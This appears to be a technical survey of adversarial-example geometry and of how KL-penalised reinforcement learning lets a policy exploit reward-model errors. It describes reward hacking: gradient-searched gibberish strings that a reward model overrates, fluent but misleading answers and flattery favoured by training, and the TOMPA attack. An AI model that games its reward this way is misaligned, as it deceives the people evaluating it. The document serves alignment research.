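This matters for photographs, whose manifold seems to have only tens of dimensions even when the images have thousands of pixels. For a sphere in 20 dimensions, an error rate of 1% allows an average distance of up to about half the radius from an input to the nearest error, so errors can be both rare and far away.

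Real data are also not spread evenly. To see whether a similar theorem could hold for the handwritten digits of MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues defined a hypothetical set of errors that contained every image beyond a certain point in the direction in which the digits vary most. This set held 1% of the images, and the average distance to it was 6.59. For a real network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to an error was 1.3. For an adversarially trained network, the error rate was higher, at 1.4%, but the average distance was about 5.0. Unlike on the spheres, a model's errors on digits can be farther away without being rarer.

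They constructed another imaginary error set in a direction in which digits hardly vary. It contained 0.01% of the images but was on average 0.084 away, so these errors were both much rarer and much closer. Such a direction leads off the manifold, and the even spread of points on a sphere cannot explain why real networks make so many errors there.

### Directions that training data never constrain

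In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) explained these off-manifold errors by counting the directions that lead off the manifold. They objected that Gilmer and colleagues had sampled their spheres too sparsely. The number of points needed to cover a manifold grows exponentially with its dimension, so 50 million points leave a 499-dimensional surface almost empty. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell therefore used one- and two-dimensional manifolds, which they could cover densely, and argued that adversarial examples exist near a manifold even when the classifier makes no mistakes on it.

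The key quantity is the codimension, the dimension of the input space minus the dimension of the manifold. To withstand small changes to its input, a classifier has to be right everywhere within some distance $\epsilon$ of the manifold. This region is a tube with as many dimensions as the input space. The training data lie only on the manifold, so they leave most of the tube unconstrained.

Adversarial training extends the constraint only to a small ball around each training point. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that, for a fixed number of training points, the share of the tube inside these balls shrinks towards zero as the codimension grows. One of their datasets, PLANES, consists of two flat squares, each 20 by 20, at a distance of 2 from each other. With 450 training points, no place on either square is more than 1 away from a training point. For balls and a tube of radius 1, their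 general formula then simplifies to

$$\text{share of the tube covered} \;\le\; \frac{1.77}{c/2 + 1},$$

where $c$ is the codimension. The balls cover at most 29% of the tube at codimension 10, 3.5% at 100 and 0.7% at 500, although they cover the squares themselves completely. In the experiments, adversarially trained networks still had adversarial examples on PLANES, at smaller and smaller distances as the codimension rose.

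High codimension does not make such errors inevitable. On the same data, a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training point, had perfect accuracy under attack. Many free directions allow errors, but the learning method determines how the model labels points along those directions.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also measured the direction of attacks on CIRCLES, a dataset of two concentric circles in a plane. At codimension 500, 93% of the perturbations were within 10 degrees of perpendicular to the manifold, but nearly all random directions would be too, because only one of the 501 dimensions runs along the circle. The result at codimension 1 is better evidence, because 88% of perturbations were within 10 degrees of perpendicular, compared with about 11% expected by chance.

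### A boundary that clings to the data

In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) argue that a neural network fills the unconstrained space badly because of how training moves the decision boundary, the surface where the classifier switches from one label to another.

They compare the boundary to a thin sheet of metal. Early in training, corrections for misclassified images quickly pull the sheet towards the manifold until the two nearly coincide. Training then slowly hammers shallow dimples into the sheet, so that it passes just below the images of one class and just above those of the other. The dimples can stay shallow because the network's confidence changes steeply perpendicular to the manifold. A tiny step in that direction therefore crosses the boundary. The step would look like noise rather than the other class,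 because images of the other class lie along the manifold.

Small networks behaved like this in two and three dimensions, where the boundary can be drawn. For CIFAR-10 photographs, Shamir and colleagues could only measure the distance from the test images to the boundary, which fell quickly at first and then levelled off. This fits the model but does not reveal the shape of the boundary.

Their more informative experiment compared two attacks on the same images. To approximate the manifold, they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs it. One attack could move only along the directions the code controls, and the other only perpendicular to them. The table gives the average distance each attack needed, as a multiple of the distance an unrestricted attack needed. The last column gives the multiple expected for the on-manifold attack if the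 classifier were equally sensitive in every direction, which is $\sqrt{n/k}$ when $k$ of $n$ directions are available.

| Images | Pixel values ($n$) | Code length ($k$) | Off-manifold attack | On-manifold attack | On-manifold, if all directions were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 16 | 1.03 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 128 | 1.01 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 3,584 | 1.02 | 5.7 | 6.5 |

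Keeping the attacker from using on-manifold directions barely lengthened the perturbation it needed, while ruling out off-manifold directions made the perturbation several times longer. The on-manifold part of an ordinary perturbation produced only 2% to 8% of the change in the classifier's output.

But the last column suggests that this asymmetry comes mostly from the number of directions. The dimpled-manifold model also requires the classifier to be especially sensitive perpendicular to the manifold, and only the CIFAR-10 results show any sign of this. On MNIST, the classifier was more sensitive along the manifold than it would be if its sensitivity were spread evenly across directions. The experiment therefore supports Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's codimension argument more clearly than the dimpled-manifold model.

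The approximation of the manifold was also rough. On ImageNet the autoencoder covered only goldfish and white sharks, and its reconstructions were at an average distance of 38.8 from the originals, about 45 times the length of the on-manifold attack. Shamir and colleagues used only the local directions of the learned manifold, which may not match the directions in which real photographs vary.

Off-manifold perturbations looked like faint noise, whereas on-manifold ones opened the loops of an "8" to make it more like a "2", or shortened and coloured an aeroplane's wings to make it more like a bird. Such on-manifold changes can alter the true label, so some of the on-manifold distances in the table may be for images that had become ambiguous.

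### How much a network accepts as a cat

More recently, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the inputs a network accepts instead of its boundary. They define the network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all images it assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. They argue that if the manifold for cats extends in nearly every direction through the space of images, then any picture of a dog is very close to an image the network would confidently call a cat.

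To sample the set, they started from images of random noise and adjusted the pixels until the network's confidence in a class passed 90%. They then estimated the set's dimension with the participation ratio,

$$d_{\mathrm{PR}} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples in the $j$-th principal direction. The ratio equals 1 if all the variation is in one direction and equals the number of pixel values if the variation is the same in every direction. For a standard CIFAR-10 classifier it was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For real photographs of a single class it was about 10.

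They tested the idea on 18 networks. Those that withstood attacks better had lower participation ratios, down to about 250, and the images they accepted were further from random noise. In one of the most robust networks, samples from the classes with the lowest ratios included recognisable horses, dogs and deer, while nearly all other samples looked like noise. CLIP, a model that matches images to text, had a participation ratio above 135,000 out of a possible 150,528 for "a photo of a bedroom", and about the same for a meaningless string of letters.

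The comparison with people is less secure than it appears from these numbers. Salvatore and colleagues compared all the images the network accepts with photographs people have taken, not with all the images people would accept. People still recognise a cat in a photograph with faint noise added, so the set of images they call cats also extends in every direction.

The sampling method can also inflate the participation ratio. Random noise varies equally in all directions, so its ratio is close to the maximum. If a fragile network labels the noise "cat" after only a tiny change, the samples are still almost pure noise, and their high ratio mainly reflects the starting images. Starting from images of a single flat colour could give a much lower ratio. The two correlations are also not independent evidence, because a network that requires larger changes will give both a greater distance and samples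 less like the original noise. The experiments establish that ordinary classifiers confidently accept a great many meaningless images close to almost any starting point, but not that dimension is the cause.

### What happens when images get larger

All these explanations suggest that attacks should become easier as the number of input dimensions grows. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested this by training 192 networks on images at four resolutions, from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. They used three collections, each available at all four resolutions: photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and AI-generated images that the classifier had to match to their generators.

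They first checked an assumption behind the strongest geometric theories. Like the theorem for spheres, these theories require each class to be spread fairly evenly over a large region. One well-known result of this type gives a lower limit on the chance that an image of a class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example nearby:

$$P \;\ge\; 1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi n \gamma}}{2\pi\sqrt{n\gamma}},$$

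where $\gamma$ is the mean squared change per pixel value and $U$ is the highest probability density within the class. If $U$ stays bounded as $n$ grows, the chance approaches certainty.

Real image classes violate this assumption. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume of a box around each class as $e^{-\lambda n}$, which makes $U$ at least $e^{\lambda n}$. For the vegetable seeds, the average $\lambda$ rose from 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 by 96. These values are rough, because the team had to add many altered copies of each picture to have enough images for the estimate. Even so, typical attacks have a $\gamma$ of $10^{-4}$ or less, which makes $\pi\gamma$ thousands of times smaller than $\lambda$. The formula then gives a negative probability, so it can't be used to predict anything.

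A robust classifier may be possible when classes are compact, but only if they are also well separated. In practice, attacks became easier at higher resolutions. For the most robust network at each resolution, the mean squared change needed for a 90% attack success rate fell about 6-fold on food, 15-fold on seeds and more than 20-fold on generated images between the smallest and largest resolutions.

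"Easier" here refers to the change per pixel. The largest images have 39 times as many pixels as the smallest, so this change would have dropped 39-fold if the perturbation's total length had stayed constant. The observed drops were smaller, so the total length grew somewhat even as the change to each pixel became harder to see.

This trend fits the codimension argument best. Raising the resolution of a picture adds many pixels but little new content, so the codimension rises much faster than the dimension of the manifold. The trend also held for a classifier built on CLIP that first resizes every image to 224 by 224 pixels, so a larger network input cannot be the whole explanation. But Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues did not measure codimension or the set of images each network accepts, and they leave open whether the cause is geometry, the data or the design of neural networks.

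Lengthening a string creates an imbalance similar to the one created by raising an image's resolution. Each added token multiplies the number of possible strings by the size of the vocabulary, and only a tiny fraction of the new strings make sense. Salvatore and colleagues expect that, for any chosen next token, there are exponentially many gibberish sequences after which a language model will give that token a high probability. The comparisons used to train a reward model likewise leave its scores on almost all gibberish unconstrained, so it probably makes many errors there.

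## Which outputs does a KL penalty rule out?

A KL penalty does not strictly rule out any output. A policy can still produce any output whose reward outweighs the penalty for departing from the reference policy. That penalty is very large for long gibberish and modest for a fluent pattern that the reference policy sometimes produces.

### The policy that the penalty favours

Without a penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the single response with the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would happen even if the reward measured quality perfectly. The penalty changes the target. For one prompt, with $x$ left out of the notation, define

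$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives $r(y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \ln Z$. If this replaces $r$ in the penalised objective, the reference policy cancels:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \;=\; \beta \ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

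The first term on the right does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier.

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian inference. The reference policy is the prior, the factor $\exp(r(y)/\beta)$ is the evidence, and $\pi^*$ is the updated belief about what to write. This reading explains why penalised training tends to preserve the reference policy's fluency and variety. It also exposes a weakness. If the reward model overrates a response by one point, the update raises that response's weight as much as it would for a real improvement of one point.

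Since the reference policy gives every string some probability, so does $\pi^*$, and the penalty can only make outputs expensive.

### The cost of a class of outputs

Let $A$ be any class of outputs, such as all responses that open with a compliment. Suppose the reference policy produces something in $A$ with probability $p$ and the trained policy does so with probability $q$. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \;\ge\; q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

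The bound holds because the divergence is the sum of three parts. The first is the right-hand side, which measures only how often the two policies produce something in $A$. The other two measure how differently the policies choose among outputs inside $A$ and among outputs outside it, and neither can be negative. Both are zero if the policy produces $A$ more often but keeps the relative odds within each group the same, so the bound is also the smallest divergence needed to produce $A$ that often.

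As $q$ approaches 1, the minimum KL divergence approaches $\ln(1/p)$. If the reference policy produces an output once in ten million responses, a policy that almost always produces it has a divergence of at least 16.1 nats. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty for that divergence is 1.6 points of reward. The minimum divergence is 7.4 nats if the policy produces the output half the time, and only 0.1 nats if it does so in 1% of responses.

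The KL divergence of 8 nats that Ziegler and colleagues aimed for would let a policy produce responses from a given class almost every time, if the reference policy does so with a probability above about 1 in 3,000. Someone who read a few thousand of the reference policy's responses would probably come across an example from such a class.

Developers can also optimise against a reward model without training the policy at all. In best-of-$n$ sampling, they draw $n$ responses from the reference policy and keep the one the reward model scores highest. The usual formula for its divergence from the reference policy is

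$$\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

which comes to 10 nats at $n = 60{,}000$. To derive it, let $u$ be the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher than a given one. For ordinary samples, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ samples it has density $nu^{n-1}$, and this density is also the factor by which best-of-$n$ changes a response's probability. The average of $\ln u$ for the best sample is $-1/n$, so the average logarithm of the factor is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$.

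This derivation assumes that no response is likely enough to turn up twice among the $n$ samples. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that without this assumption the formula is only an upper bound. In its counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other, so the divergence never exceeds $\ln 2$ (0.69 nats), while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. If no response has a probability above $\delta$, the formula is too high by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. It is therefore very accurate for long responses but can be far too high for one-word answers.

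Two policies with the same KL divergence can produce very different outputs. Best-of-$n$ multiplies the probability of any output by at most $n$. With 60,000 samples, which corresponds to a divergence of 10 nats, it can raise the probability of a one-in-ten-million class of outputs to at most 0.6%, however highly the reward model scores them. By the bound above, a trained policy at the same divergence could produce that class about two thirds of the time.

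### One string of gibberish and many

How large a KL penalty does gibberish incur? Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, searched for token sequences that score highly under Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model. They adapted methods for jailbreaking chatbots, using the reward model's gradients to guide token swaps in a 133-token sequence over 1,000 rounds.

The best string scored about 2.6 points above the average response of Llama 2-chat, the language model used as the reference policy. Its log-probability under Llama 2-chat was about −1,340 nats, or −10 per token, as if someone had drawn each token at random from some 24,000 options.

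Kwa and colleagues then considered a policy that emits this string 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like Llama 2-chat. Its divergence is 13.35 nats and its average reward rises by only 0.026. A policy with the same divergence could instead sample only from the top 1 in 630,000 of Llama 2-chat's own responses, as ranked by the reward model. The table applies the bound to this string and to two less extreme classes.

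| Probability under the reference policy | Cost of 1% of responses (nats) | Cost of half of responses (nats) | Cost of nearly all responses (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3,000 | 0.02 | 3.3 | 8.0 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.11 | 7.4 | 16.1 |
| The string found by Kwa and colleagues | 13.3 | 669 | 1,340 |

The last row gives the KL divergence of a policy that always produces one particular string. A reward model that overrates that string probably overrates many others like it, and a policy could spread its probability over all of them. Its KL divergence would then depend on the total probability of the whole class under the reference model. If $10^{100}$ equally probable strings scored just as well, the policy would need 230 fewer nats, or about 1,110, which would still be far out of reach for most training runs. But no one has counted these strings, so 1,340 nats is only an upper limit on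 the KL divergence needed to reach gibberish that Starling overrates.

A KL penalty restricts long strange passages more than short ones. The divergence of a whole response is the sum of the divergences at each token, so ten strange tokens at 10 nats each add about 100 nats, whatever surrounds them. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) makes a related argument about training on reasoning problems where the reward depends only on whether the final answer matches the majority of sampled answers. Changing the whole chain of reasoning adds to the divergence at every step, whereas changing only the answer adds to it at a few tokens, so the optimisation favours leaving the reasoning alone and shifting the answer. By the same logic, exploiting an error that needs one phrase should incur a much smaller KL penalty than exploiting one that needs a page of nonsense.

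### When a rare output pays for itself

The string from the search was a poor bargain because its score was only slightly higher than that of ordinary text. A bigger error could change the sum. Kwa and colleagues worked out how big it would have to be by writing the proxy reward, the score that training optimises, as

$$U = V + X,$$

where $V$ is the true utility of a response and $X$ is the reward model's error. The answer depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how fast the probability of very large values falls. A distribution is heavy-tailed if this probability falls more slowly than any exponential, so that $e^{sx}\,\mathbb{P}(X > x)$ grows without limit for every $s > 0$. Otherwise it is light-tailed, as the normal distribution is.

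If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies earn as much of it as one likes at a divergence as close to zero as one likes. The proof constructs one. Choose a high threshold $t$, and raise the probability of scoring above $t$ to $c/t$, for some fixed $c$. This adds at least about $c$ to the average reward, since a share $c/t$ of responses now score more than $t$. By the bound on classes, the cost is roughly

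$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{1}{\mathbb{P}(U>t)}.$$

Suppose the chance of a score above $t$ is $t^{-3}$, and set $c = 10$. At $t = 10{,}000$, the policy must score above $t$ in one response out of 1,000, which requires a KL divergence of 0.02 nats. At $t = 1{,}000{,}000$, it must do so in one response out of 100,000, and the KL divergence drops to 0.0003 nats. The gain is at least about 10 points in both cases. With an exponential tail, the same gain would require about 10 nats at any threshold, and with a normal tail, the required KL divergence would rise with the threshold.

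True utility barely changes in this construction. A second theorem shows that if $V$ is light-tailed, a policy's average utility approaches the reference policy's as the divergence between the two policies approaches zero. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

The theorem proves that such policies exist, not that training would find them. In the example with $t = 10{,}000$, the reference policy would produce a suitable response once in a trillion attempts, and a policy that learns from its own samples would have to produce one before it could learn to repeat it. Kwa and colleagues accept that the result depends on how training proceeds, and they note that a bounded reward prevents the problem.

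They did produce the pattern in one training run, after building a heavy tail into the reward. They used a reward model's score as the true utility and added an error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. The policy was Pythia 1B, a small open language model, and the training adjusted the penalty automatically to hold the divergence near a target. Midway through training, the policy produced reasonable text with more "the" than usual, but later its responses contained a very large number of them and the proxy reward passed one billion. An ordinary KL penalty failed to keep the policy fluent when the reward for a disfluent habit was large enough.

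A harsher penalty would outweigh the reward from this strategy. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proposes one based on the chi-squared divergence, which averages the ratio of the two policies' probabilities instead of its logarithm. Raising a class from probability $p$ to $q$ then adds roughly $q^2/p$ to the divergence. In the example above, the chi-squared divergence rises from about one million at the lower threshold to 100 million at the higher one, while the KL divergence falls. The paper justifies its choice on statistical grounds. The error of a learned reward on the policy's outputs can grow with the square root of the chi-squared divergence, and the penalty offsets this error. But too strong a penalty restricts the policy so much that it misses real improvements.

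If $V$ and $X$ are instead light-tailed and independent, and utility has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the optimal policy's true utility without limit. This is because the factor $\exp(U/\beta)$ in the formula for $\pi^*$ splits into $\exp(V/\beta)$ times $\exp(X/\beta)$, so when the two are independent, utility shifts exactly as if the policy were optimising it directly. The error uses up some of the divergence but does no other harm. If both are normal, with variances of 4 for utility and 1 for error, 80% of every gain in proxy reward is a gain in true utility.

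Kwa and colleagues checked both results with simulated best-of-$n$ sampling, for $n$ up to 65,536. With normally distributed error, utility rose steadily with $n$. With heavier-tailed errors, utility usually rose at first, then began to fall between 100 and 1,000 samples. With the heaviest-tailed error they tried, utility never rose noticeably.

### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

The direct evidence comes from two small reward models that are now several years old. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random token sequences with a model built on Pythia 1.4B, and the scores looked approximately normal. Starling's scores on random sequences were ambiguous, but its scores on 16,000 texts sampled from Llama 2-chat also looked approximately normal. The Llama 2-chat result matters most because those texts come from a realistic reference policy. The string search found no very high scores,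 which also suggests that such scores are rare.

This evidence does not extend very far into the tail. A sample of 16,000 texts contains almost no information about scores that fewer than 1 in 16,000 texts would get. Confining a policy to the top 1 in 16,000 takes 9.7 nats of KL divergence, so a policy with more than about 10 nats can reach scores that the sample did not cover. The search went further but tried only a tiny fraction of all possible sequences. Each score is also the sum of utility and error, so a light tail in the scores suggests, but does not prove, a light tail in the error.

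Independence, the assumption that a response's true quality carries no information about how badly the reward model misjudges it, is more doubtful. Kwa and colleagues expect it to be false in practice. In earlier experiments, optimising against small reward models eventually lowered true quality, which should not happen if errors are light-tailed and independent. They suggest that features that raise the error may also make a response worse.

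They also give an example in which a seemingly harmless kind of dependence is enough. Utility follows a standard normal distribution. The reward model adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 2 to responses with utility between −1 and 1, and makes no error on the others. The error averages zero at every level of utility and has a light tail. Yet as the required score rises, the average utility of the responses that reach it falls back to zero. A score above 6 can come from an exceptional response, which has a probability of about one in a billion, or from a mediocre response with a large error, which is over a million times as likely.

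Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied dependence more systematically. Their model of optimisation keeps only the outputs whose proxy score is above a threshold $m$, which then rises. When the goal and the error are jointly normal, the average value of the goal grows as

$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\; m,$$

where $a$ is the variance of the goal, $b$ the variance of the error and $c$ their covariance. If the goal varies more than the error, the fraction is positive for any possible covariance, and optimisation keeps helping. But if the error varies more, and the reward model overrates bad responses more than good ones, the fraction can be negative. With $a = 1$, $b = 4$ and $c = -1.5$, each extra point of proxy reward lowers the goal by a quarter of a point. No heavy tail is needed for optimisation to do harm.

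Heavy-tailed error can make further optimisation harmful, not just useless. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call these the strong and weak forms of the law, and prove that which one occurs depends on the tail of the error. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of the strong form, the largest errors fall on the worst outputs, and optimisation drives the goal to its lowest possible value.

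A language model policy can easily exploit a reward model's error when the reward model overrates an output and the KL penalty for producing that output is small. A reward model that overrates gibberish makes a large error, because gibberish has almost no value, but the KL penalty discourages the policy from producing it. The policy can more easily exploit a reward model that overrates mediocre answers that sound confident, because the penalty for producing them is small.

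### Choosing between fluent outputs

The optimal policy's choice between two particular outputs follows from dividing the formula for one by the formula for the other. The constant $Z$ cancels, which leaves

$$\ln\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and a fluent but misleading answer scores 1 point above a good one, so the reward model predicts that people would prefer it only 73% of the time. Dividing that point by $\beta$ gives 10 nats, which multiplies the odds of the misleading answer over the good one by about 22,000. The optimal policy therefore favours the misleading answer unless the reference policy is at least about 22,000 times as likely to write the good one. Gibberish that is 1,000 nats less likely than the good answer would need an advantage of more than 100 points to be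 favoured, and the best string that Kwa and colleagues found had an advantage of 2.6.

This protection depends on $\beta$, and a KL penalty can be too weak to rule out even gibberish. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes 0.001 as a commonly used value. At that setting, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds by more than $10^{43}$, and 1,000 nats of improbability lower a response's score by only one point. The gibberish string, at 1,340 nats, would lose 1.34 points, which is less than its reward advantage over an average response, although fluent responses with high scores would still compete with it. The effect of a given $\beta$ also depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

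GX-Chen and colleagues also used the formula to predict when a policy would switch from one kind of output to another. In a small simulation, one group of outputs had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of about −4.05 under the reference policy. Another had a reward of 1.0 and a log-probability of −5.95. The two should be equally likely at $\beta = 0.25/1.90 \approx 0.13$, and the policy's preference did switch between $\beta = 0.15$ and $\beta = 0.10$.

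When two outputs have the same reward, the last term is zero, so the optimal policy keeps exactly the odds between them that the reference policy gave, whatever the value of $\beta$. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) applies this to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program accepts or rejects each answer. If the program accepts some wrong answers, the optimal policy makes accepted answers more common, but for each prompt, the share of them that are wrong is the same as under the reference policy for any $\beta$. Likewise, if a reward model gives a sound answer and a fluent false one the same score, the optimal policy keeps the reference policy's odds between them.

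Real training can depart from this result. To measure by how much, Li and colleagues trained a tiny language model, with about 100,000 parameters, on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. There were only 100 possible answers, so they could compute every probability exactly. For each problem, the checking program accepted the right answer and one wrong one. In some runs each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, and in others many or all of the problems shared one. The program's error rate was the same in every run.

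Before reinforcement learning, wrong answers held about 13% of the probability on accepted answers. The formula predicts that this share will not change. Without a KL penalty, the share fell to 2.5% when each problem had its own wrong answer. When all 64 problems had the same wrong answer, the share averaged 16% but ranged from 2% to 56% across the ten runs. At the next larger learning rate, that answer gained about 60 percentage points on average and rose in all ten runs.

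This happens because all the problems share one set of parameters. Training on a problem where a particular wrong answer is accepted raises that answer's probability on every problem, and training on a problem where it is rejected lowers it. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network, the effect of sharing a wrong answer disappeared. They also compared two repairs to the program that removed the same number of errors, one by removing a shared wrong answer and the other by removing scattered ones. Removing the shared answer gave higher accuracy, by 8 percentage points at the standard learning rate and by 38 at the larger one.

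A fluent habit that a reward model overrates on most prompts, such as flattery, resembles the shared wrong answer. If the result carries over, ordinary training could make such a habit more common than the formula predicts and suppress errors that raise the reward on only a few prompts. Whether it carries over is very uncertain, because the answers were only two digits long, the wrong answers were planted in the model beforehand, and the direction of the change depended on the learning rate.

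Training may also drop good outputs that the formula would keep. The KL penalty averages over the policy's own outputs, so it penalizes the policy only slightly for abandoning most of what the reference policy writes. For example, best-of-$n$ at $n = 60{,}000$ has a divergence of 10 nats from the reference policy, but the divergence in the opposite direction, averaged over the reference policy's outputs, is nearly 60,000 nats, according to the formula in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024). According to *ARMOR* (2026), this asymmetry causes a failure in reasoning training, in which the policy settles on a few "shortcut" solutions that the reference policy already produces and loses other valid ones.

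A model can also collapse because it is too simple to represent $\pi^*$. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained bigram models, which choose each token from the previous one alone, to produce sequences that a rule accepts. With a weak penalty, nearly all their outputs became acceptable, but variety fell almost to zero. Other bigram models were much closer to $\pi^*$, even though one of them produced acceptable sequences only 43% of the time. The same pattern appeared with all eight starting models. Large language models are far more flexible, so the experiment shows a possible mechanism but doesn't indicate how large the effect would be in them.

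Strengthening the penalty brings the policy back towards the formula. In the multiplication experiment with a separate wrong answer for each problem, Li and colleagues raised $\beta$ from 0 to 0.3. The share of accepted answers that were wrong returned to its starting value of about 13%, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%. Most of that loss came from restoring wrong answers that training had suppressed. The rest came from answers that the program rejected, which the policy also kept producing under the stronger penalty.

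## Does sampling from a language model keep a policy fluent without a penalty?

Sampling keeps a policy fluent at the start of training but does not guarantee that it stays fluent. Training can reinforce only responses the policy has written, and at first these are ordinary language. But every update changes what the policy writes next, and a series of small changes can end in gibberish if the reward rises along the way.

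### Learning from the policy's own samples

Developers usually train language models against a reward with policy-gradient methods, which rely on the identity

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(y)\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y)\big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters and $r(y)$ for the reward of a response $y$. The left side is the direction of change that raises the average reward fastest. The right side is an average over the policy's own responses, so a training program can estimate it by sampling.

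In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method, the policy generates several responses to each prompt. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. An update then makes responses that scored above average more probable and those that scored below average less probable.

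This method uses only the scores of responses that the policy writes, unlike the gradient-guided string search by Kwa and colleagues. An output of probability $p$ first appears after $1/p$ responses on average. Llama 2-chat would write the gibberish string from that search about once in $10^{582}$ responses. Even if $10^{100}$ equally probable strings worked just as well, one of them would appear only once in $10^{482}$ responses. A pass through 10,000 prompts with eight responses each produces 80,000 responses.

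The limit comes from sampling, not from the objective. Imagine that every output has its own adjustable probability and that training uses exact averages instead of samples. Under a variant called the natural policy gradient, the policy after a training time $t$ is then

$$\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\big(t\, r(y)\big).$$

This is the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, with $\beta = 1/t$. In this idealised case, stopping early has the same effect as a penalty, and training forever pushes the policy to the highest-scoring output, even if that output is gibberish. In real training, the probability of an output that is never sampled changes only as a side effect of updates on other outputs, which share the same parameters.

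### A path of rising reward

Whether these side effects can lead to gibberish depends on how the outputs in between are rewarded. Suppose an exploit consists of ten odd tokens in a row, and the policy gives each a probability of 1 in 1,000 in its position. All ten will appear together about once in $10^{30}$ responses. But if each added token raises the score a little, the policy will write the first after about 1,000 responses, training will make it common, and the second will appear after about 1,000 more. The policy could find all ten in about 10,000 responses, plus however many it takes to reinforce each step.

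Training does not make partial versions more common if the score stays flat until all ten tokens are in place, and it makes them rarer if they score lower than ordinary text.

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) proves a formal version of this argument for a simplified language model. Training adjusts only the model's last layer, and each prompt has one correct response of $N$ tokens from a vocabulary of $k$. When the reward depends only on the complete response, the number of scored responses needed for training grows roughly as $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the probability of the correct response under the starting model. If the starting model does no better than random guessing, $\alpha$ is $k^{-N}$, so the number needed can grow exponentially with the length of the response.

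Rewarding the model after each token if the response is correct so far removes this obstacle. The number of responses that must be scored then grows in proportion to $N$ and, at worst, to $k$. With $N = 20$ tokens and a vocabulary of $k = 10$, the factor falls from $10^{20}$ to 200. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu simulated this on prompts for which the starting model had almost no chance of giving the correct response. Rewarding only complete responses left that chance at zero, while rewarding each token raised it.

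A reward model falls between these two cases. It scores only complete responses, but the score is graded, so a response with part of an exploit may score slightly higher than one with none of it. For example, when Kwa and colleagues rewarded the word "the", each extra "the" raised the reward, so the policy could move away from fluent text gradually. No one has shown that a similar series of small increases in reward leads from fluent text to the string that their gradient search found.

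### Training from a scrambled start

Zhang and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether policy gradients can find gibberish that a reward model overrates. In their method, the Token Mapping Perturbation Attack (TOMPA), the policy writes a response, a program replaces each token with another according to a fixed table, and the reward model scores the result as an answer to the original prompt.

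The table works like a cipher, turning a clear sentence from the policy into nonsense before it reaches the reward model. It stays the same for all prompts throughout training. Although the policy starts as an ordinary chat model, the reward model receives no natural language from the first step onwards, so the search in effect starts from gibberish instead of fluent text.

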